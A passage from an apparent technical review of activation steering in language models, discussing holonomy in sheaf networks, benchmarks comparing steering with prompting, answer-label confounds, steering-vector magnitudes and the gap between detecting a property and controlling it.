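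Harmonic mass also depends on the choice of coordinates. Let d be the difference between the two paraphrases at the lower layer, and let R be the fitted rotation from that layer's coordinates to the next layer's. Everything else cancels around the square, which leaves d − Rd. If the axes match perfectly, R is the identity and the square contributes nothing. But reversing the arbitrary sign of one axis in the upper layer changes R to diag(1, −1), and a difference of (0, 1) then contributes (0, 2). Harmonic mass therefore measures how much the leading axes change from layer to layer under some sign convention, and isn't a property of the model alone. It may still be a useful warning sign of fragility.

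### Whether a network uses its rotations

A network can have holonomy without using it. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (Grover and Bourgerie, 2026) tests whether sheaf neural networks use theirs, a question that has a precise meaning for these networks. A sheaf neural network processes graphs and learns a rotation for each edge, which it applies to the information that passes along that edge. Because the rotations are part of the network's computation, researchers can replace them and observe the effect. In a language model, the rotations between groups exist only in the researcher's analysis.

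One experiment trained three-layer networks to count the triangles in a graph. A triangle is the shortest loop that can have holonomy, a net rotation from going around the loop, and three layers let a signal travel all the way around it. In a simplified version of the network, the signals that travel around the triangle in both directions add up to 2 cos θ times the original when they return, where θ is the net rotation. That is 2 times the original with no rotation, 1.73 times at 30 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, so rotation affects what the network can detect but doesn't necessarily improve detection.

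Training produced holonomy. The average net rotation around a triangle was about 1 degree after training on 30 graphs and about 45 degrees after training on 3,000. Grover and Bourgerie then took the trained networks and, without retraining them, either replaced the rotations with similar ones that cancel around every loop, shuffled them between edges, or removed them.

With 30 or 100 training graphs, none of these changes had much effect. With 1,000, removing the holonomy raised the mean squared error by 1.53, shuffling raised it by 1.67, and removing all the rotations raised it by 1.96. The scale is standardised so that always guessing the training average gives an error of about 1, so these large increases show that the networks trained on 1,000 graphs depended on their learned rotations.

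That still doesn't show that they counted triangles by means of holonomy. The replacement that cancels around loops also alters the individual rotations, and every later layer had adapted to the originals. Several controls point away from holonomy:

- Networks trained from the start without rotations could do better than those with learned rotations. Their error was 0.179 with 3,000 training graphs.
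- A simple regression on the number of connections at each point reached an error of 0.053 with only 30 training graphs.
- Networks with more rotation around triangles didn't count more accurately, and removing the holonomy didn't harm them more.
- On graphs where every point has six connections, which removes the shortcut through connection counts, networks developed rotation around triangles without learning to count them.

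Grover and Bourgerie conclude that a trained network can rely on its rotations even if the task doesn't require them. The study covers small networks, artificial graphs and rotations in a plane, so its findings can't establish what a language model does. But they show that a measurement of holonomy is far from sufficient evidence that holonomy matters, even when the researcher can switch it off directly.

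### Steering by transport

None of these studies steers a language model by carrying an edit from one local coordinate system to another. Javidnia only measures his models. Manifold steering changes direction from point to point, but it follows a fitted curve and doesn't convert an edit between local axes.

Grant and Wang come closest to a gauge-based intervention. They tried to steer using the loop structure of their paraphrase network, but it brought no improvement. They had more success with a simpler method that ignores loops and steers along directions in which paraphrases differ. On Llama-2-7B, the best version preserved 31.0% of facts, compared with 13.7% for an ordinary difference of means and 4.2% for a random vector. On the more robust Mistral-7B, the best version did no better than a random vector, within the margin of error. They counted any change in the output as a change of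 style, so every method scored 100% on that measure, including the random vector. The results therefore show which edits do less damage, but not which ones produce the intended style.

The calculation for steering by transport would be short. Let B₁ and B₂ be matrices whose columns are the axes of two groups, and let Q be the rotation from the first group to the second. A steering vector v from the first group becomes

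v′ = B₂ Q B₁ᵀ v

in the second. This discards any part of v outside the first group's axes. With 32 axes out of 3,072, that part could be most of the vector, so the editor would have to measure it first.

The method would have to outperform adding v unchanged, which already carries a vector consistently between contexts because they all share one residual stream. It would also be useful to compare v′ with a new vector computed from examples in the second group, which v′ is meant to approximate. All three vectors should have the same length.

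A researcher could test whether holonomy matters for steering by carrying v to the same group along two different routes and steering with each result. If the two vectors differed only in directions that barely affect the output, the holonomy would be real but irrelevant to steering. If one vector kept the intended effect and the other lost it, that would be the first direct evidence that an editor needs to account for holonomy.

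## Behavioural tests of what a steering edit does

Most of the calculations so far concern only the next token, so a researcher has to look at the text the model writes after an edit to see whether the edit kept its intended effect. Even then, an edit may raise a target score for an uninteresting reason.

### What each measurement guards against

The first requirement is to compare steered and unsteered outputs on the same prompts. Without this check, an edit that does nothing could be credited with an effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparisons between vectors don't rule this out.

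Testing the edited model on unrelated tasks helps detect edits that raise the target score by breaking the model. For example, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones.

Fluency checks catch a similar failure in the text. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese and measured the share of Chinese characters in its output. When he steered at the last layer, the share was close to 1 at every strength he tried, but the output tended to collapse into repetition. A model that only repeats one Chinese character would score 1, so he also counted repeated word sequences.

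A dose-response curve plots the effect of an edit against its strength. It guards against judging a method only at a strength too weak to work or strong enough to ruin the text. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to stop wrapping JSON data in formatting marks. The marks appeared in every answer below a strength of 2.5 and in none above 3.5, so testing only at a strength of 2 would have made the direction look useless.

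Strength settings are not comparable between methods because each method scales its vector differently. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots success against the relative size of the change in the activation.

Steering with random directions of the same length tests whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction or would result from any direction of that length. In Srivastav's experiment, steering along the language direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters from 0 to 0.994, while random directions of the same length raised it to 0.027. The difference was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where random directions in the late layers also changed the language of some of the output.

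This random-direction control is safe in the residual stream of a Llama-type model, because rotating a uniformly random direction gives another uniformly random direction of the same length. Inside an attention head, a researcher can instead draw random vectors with the same covariance Σ as the activations and match their size using √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), a measure of length that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

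A steering vector can outperform random directions fairly easily, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space mostly misses whatever the model is sensitive to. A stricter control uses vectors computed for other tasks, scaled to the same length as the vector being tested.

### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean

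3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer full of the concept that ignores the instruction gets nothing. They tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength would not inflate the result.

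Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741, and the difference of means 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, averaged 0.165. This was disappointing because training an autoencoder takes far more computation than calculating a difference of means. The score may be low partly because Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder directions using automatically generated labels, some of which are poor.

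Newer methods have beaten prompting on these scores. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with 15 metrics. These cover fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness, and also how well a method works with less training data or in other languages. For the main comparison they rescaled eleven measures of damage, averaged them with equal weight, and plotted the average against how strongly the text expressed the concept.

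Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. The table gives scores for three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B, all on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR learns a steering direction and a gate that sets the strength for each token, and it edits all layers. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
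|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR produces more of the concept but reduces relevance. The difference of means is worse than prompting in every column. Its gain in concept was the same in the other languages (0.31), but its losses more than doubled, so someone who checked only the target behaviour would wrongly conclude that the vector transferred perfectly.

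For all methods that edit a single layer, Yang and colleagues edited layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and less than halfway through the larger model's 42. In the smaller model, Wu and colleagues got 0.297 from the difference of means at layer 10 but only 0.178 at layer 20, so using layer 20 probably understates how well this method can work.

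*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on more practical tasks, using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The gap was widest for instructions about form, such as answering in lowercase or without commas. Models complied in 89.9% to 95.6% of cases when the instruction was in the prompt, but in 28.0% to 39.3% with the best steering method for each model. No steering method got a model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". This may be because most of these methods push in the same direction at every token, while the instruction requires particular words at a particular point.

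Elsewhere the results were mixed. The best steering methods beat prompting on multi-turn tool-use conversations, but the margins were small and the success rates low. On Qwen, the best method completed 10.5% of 600 conversations and prompting completed 9.5%, a difference of six conversations. On Llama, adding a difference of means shortened the model's reasoning by 19% but reduced its accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting the model to reason more briefly shortened its reasoning by 30% and reduced accuracy by only 3.4 points.

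Steering did relatively well at helping models recognise unsafe actions by a command-line agent, where one method beat prompting by 1.4 points on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma. On the same test, Inference-Time Intervention left Qwen's accuracy unchanged at 37.15%. The edit may have changed few or no answers. Without a dose-response curve, readers can't tell whether the method fails at this task or was applied too weakly.

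### Changing the answer labels

Benchmarks measure how much a steering edit changes a score, but the score can change for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the cylindrical hypothesis, tested for this with multiple-choice questions. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes everyday behaviour in various settings and labels it taboo, normal or expected.

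Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from questions in which A means taboo, B means normal and C means expected. If the vector makes the model answer "expected" more often, it may represent the idea of expected behaviour, or it may just promote the letter C. To distinguish these explanations, Gao and colleagues asked the same questions with the labels attached to different letters, keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed.

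The experiment used 1,536 test pairs and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2). The table shows how far steering moved the model's preference towards the target's original letter, and towards the target's meaning under the new lettering. The numbers are average shifts in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

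| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The edit mostly followed the letter. How much it did so can be estimated from the last three rows, where two labels swap letters and the third keeps its own. This estimate is not in the paper. An edit that affected only letters might raise C by 2 and lower A by 2. The shift from "taboo" towards "expected" would then be −4 when those two labels swap letters and +2 in each of the other two swaps, so it would average zero. Any change to B would also cancel. By the same reasoning, an edit that affects only meaning should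 average zero in the letter column. The actual averages are 3.63 for the letter and 0.92 for the meaning. They add up to 4.55, close to the 4.63 measured with the original lettering. If the two parts add, about four fifths of the effect came from the letter and one fifth from the meaning.

This test resembles the relabelling tests that rewrite a model along its gauge orbit, although Gao and colleagues don't draw the comparison. Both change an arbitrary convention and check whether the finding survives. If an edit represents a meaning, its effect should move to that meaning's new letter, much as a covariant edit moves to the new coordinates. But algebra guarantees that a gauge transformation leaves every output the same, while new lettering changes the prompt, and a model may understand one version less well. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pairs that a model answered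 correctly under all six letterings before steering, and the letter still had the larger effect.

The experiments also varied the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) and the order of the rows. In every model, the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its sequence than on the row's position on the page. A vector built on C, for example, also promoted Z and 3, though less strongly. Averaged over all these variations, the effect depended more on the symbol than on the meaning in three models, while the reverse was true in Qwen.

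The result also varied by task, though the difference may come from the layers edited rather than the task. Questions about whether one sentence implies another gave the same overall pattern. With Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the edit followed the meaning under all five new letterings. However, that test edited middle layers, whereas the others edited layers about three quarters of the way through the model. On NormBank, too, the meaning had the larger effect halfway through the model, and the letter had the larger effect only in later layers.

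A measurement by Gao and colleagues bears on the claim that many steering vectors are interchangeable. They found the directions, between 2 and 16 per model, that most affect the model's choice between letters, and split each steering vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along them had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. Predictions from the Jacobian correlated with the measured effects at 0.83 to 0.96. So most of a steering vector can be irrelevant to one particular output, consistent with the null-space argument. The measurement covers only the choice between letters in a single token, so the remainder could still affect longer text.

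Tests on longer text can give different results from multiple-choice tests. Gao and colleagues compared the effects of published Llama-2 vectors on multiple-choice questions and on 918 free answers. The refusal vector produced a large shift on the multiple-choice questions but no increase in refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made the free answers more sycophantic.

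### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

A steering vector might work by putting the model into the state it would reach if the prompt called for the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this for function vectors, which are averages of attention-head outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task.

One task was translation from English to Spanish. A correct prompt gives ten word pairs, such as dog and *perro*, followed by a word to translate. A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly, so it no longer demonstrates the task. The difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token is the natural change that a correct demonstration makes. If steering recreates the natural state, replacing the shuffled activation with the correct one should restore the translation, and so should adding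 a steering vector of the same length as the natural change.

The tests covered one task and one early layer in each of two models, with 64 new prompts per model. The reference is the effect of replacing the last token's activation at that layer and every later layer, which gives the full effect of the correct prompt on the next token. The table shows each effect as a share of this reference.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
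|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Usual length divided by natural length | 77 | 26 |

The effective vectors were tens of times longer than the natural change, and the natural activation by itself had almost no effect. This is good evidence that steering didn't recreate the natural state at these two sites.

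The short vectors may have failed only because they were short, so their failure doesn't show that the steering direction is wrong. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, multiplying the Qwen vector by 77 should raise its effect from 0.007 to about 0.54, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.44, about half the measured effect.

The ratios also depend on how little the natural activation changes at an early layer. Task information from the examples may not yet have reached the last token, in which case the natural change is small there and grows in later layers. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be represented at other tokens or built up in later layers. They chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so they make no claim about how common such ratios are.

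The controls show that comparing a steering vector with random directions is not enough to establish that it is specific to its task. In Qwen, the steering vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but three other vectors of that length, including one computed for another task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, none of the alternatives exceeded 0.085, so the direction did matter there.

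### Detecting a property and controlling it

To steer a property, people often look for a direction that detects it. This fails if, for example, a coordinate separates real places from invented ones but has no effect on the output.

Bhalla and colleagues listed this discrepancy as an obstacle to controlling models through interpretability, and Wu and colleagues' benchmark shows how large it can be. The detection score below is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

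| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high. This fits the earlier point that probe weights need conversion before they are added to an activation. Choosing autoencoder directions by how well they detect concepts greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

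Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B about invented places, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and it made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe on its activations separated real names from invented ones perfectly (AUC 1.000). Steering along the difference between the mean activations for real and invented names made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

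Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the rows of the output matrix. The detection direction is the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones. The refusal direction is the average row for words that begin refusals minus the average row for words that begin compliant answers. The two directions had a cosine of 0.12, and the value was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models they tried. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they regard 0.12 as a small but real alignment.

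The choice of words could explain nearly all of it. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction gives each of its ten words a weight of 1/5, and the refusal direction gives each of its eight a weight of 1/4. If the rows were all perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 · 0.5) ≈ 0.11

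This would also explain why the number is so similar across models and why training a model to follow instructions didn't change it.

The cosine also differs between equivalent descriptions of the same model, because moving the final normalisation's gains into the output matrix changes every direction read from that matrix's rows.

Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour is steerable. One direction both detected the JSON marks and easily removed them, while none of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. But a separately computed detector for the same marks was nearly perpendicular to that direction.

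"Failed control" is also too strong a description of the results for invented places. Adding the detection direction built from cautious words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Compared with no steering, a mixture that turned this direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 harder questions about invented facts, and from 40% to 73% on 30 easier ones. It caused one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, the unturned direction gave 85% refusals and the turned one 90%, a difference of one question, so the benefit of turning it remains unproven.

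### Equal scores and different internal routes

Two edits can get similar scores on a behavioural test while changing largely different directions inside the model. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and to write the state down after each move. They found the directions that represent the current state and used them to change the state without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases. A function vector produced the same target state in 64% of cases, but this edit had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the first and lay mostly outside the directions that represent the state.

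The two edits look like a stronger and a weaker version of the same thing when judged by the next state alone. To find out what the first edit did, Shih and colleagues also changed the next move. The model's answer changed accordingly, which means that it was computing with the altered state and hadn't just been pushed towards one answer. Such a test requires a task with known rules, and nobody has an equivalent rule for honesty or politeness. Even a low cosine between two edits doesn't show that they do different things, because later layers could turn both into the same internal change.

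None of these tests repeats the evaluation after rewriting the model in equivalent coordinates. To be useful, such a test would rerun the whole method on the rewritten model, including the choice of direction and strength, because an edit that is only converted correctly to the new coordinates is mathematically guaranteed to get the same score.

Most methods in these benchmarks would probably pass, because they edit the residual stream. Inference-Time Intervention is the most likely to fail, because its strength depends on the coordinates inside each head. Cai and colleagues could test this by running the method on a copy of Llama with different coordinates inside its heads and adding the score to their results as one more row. If the score changed, the method's ranking would depend partly on the coordinates Meta happened to use when it released the model.
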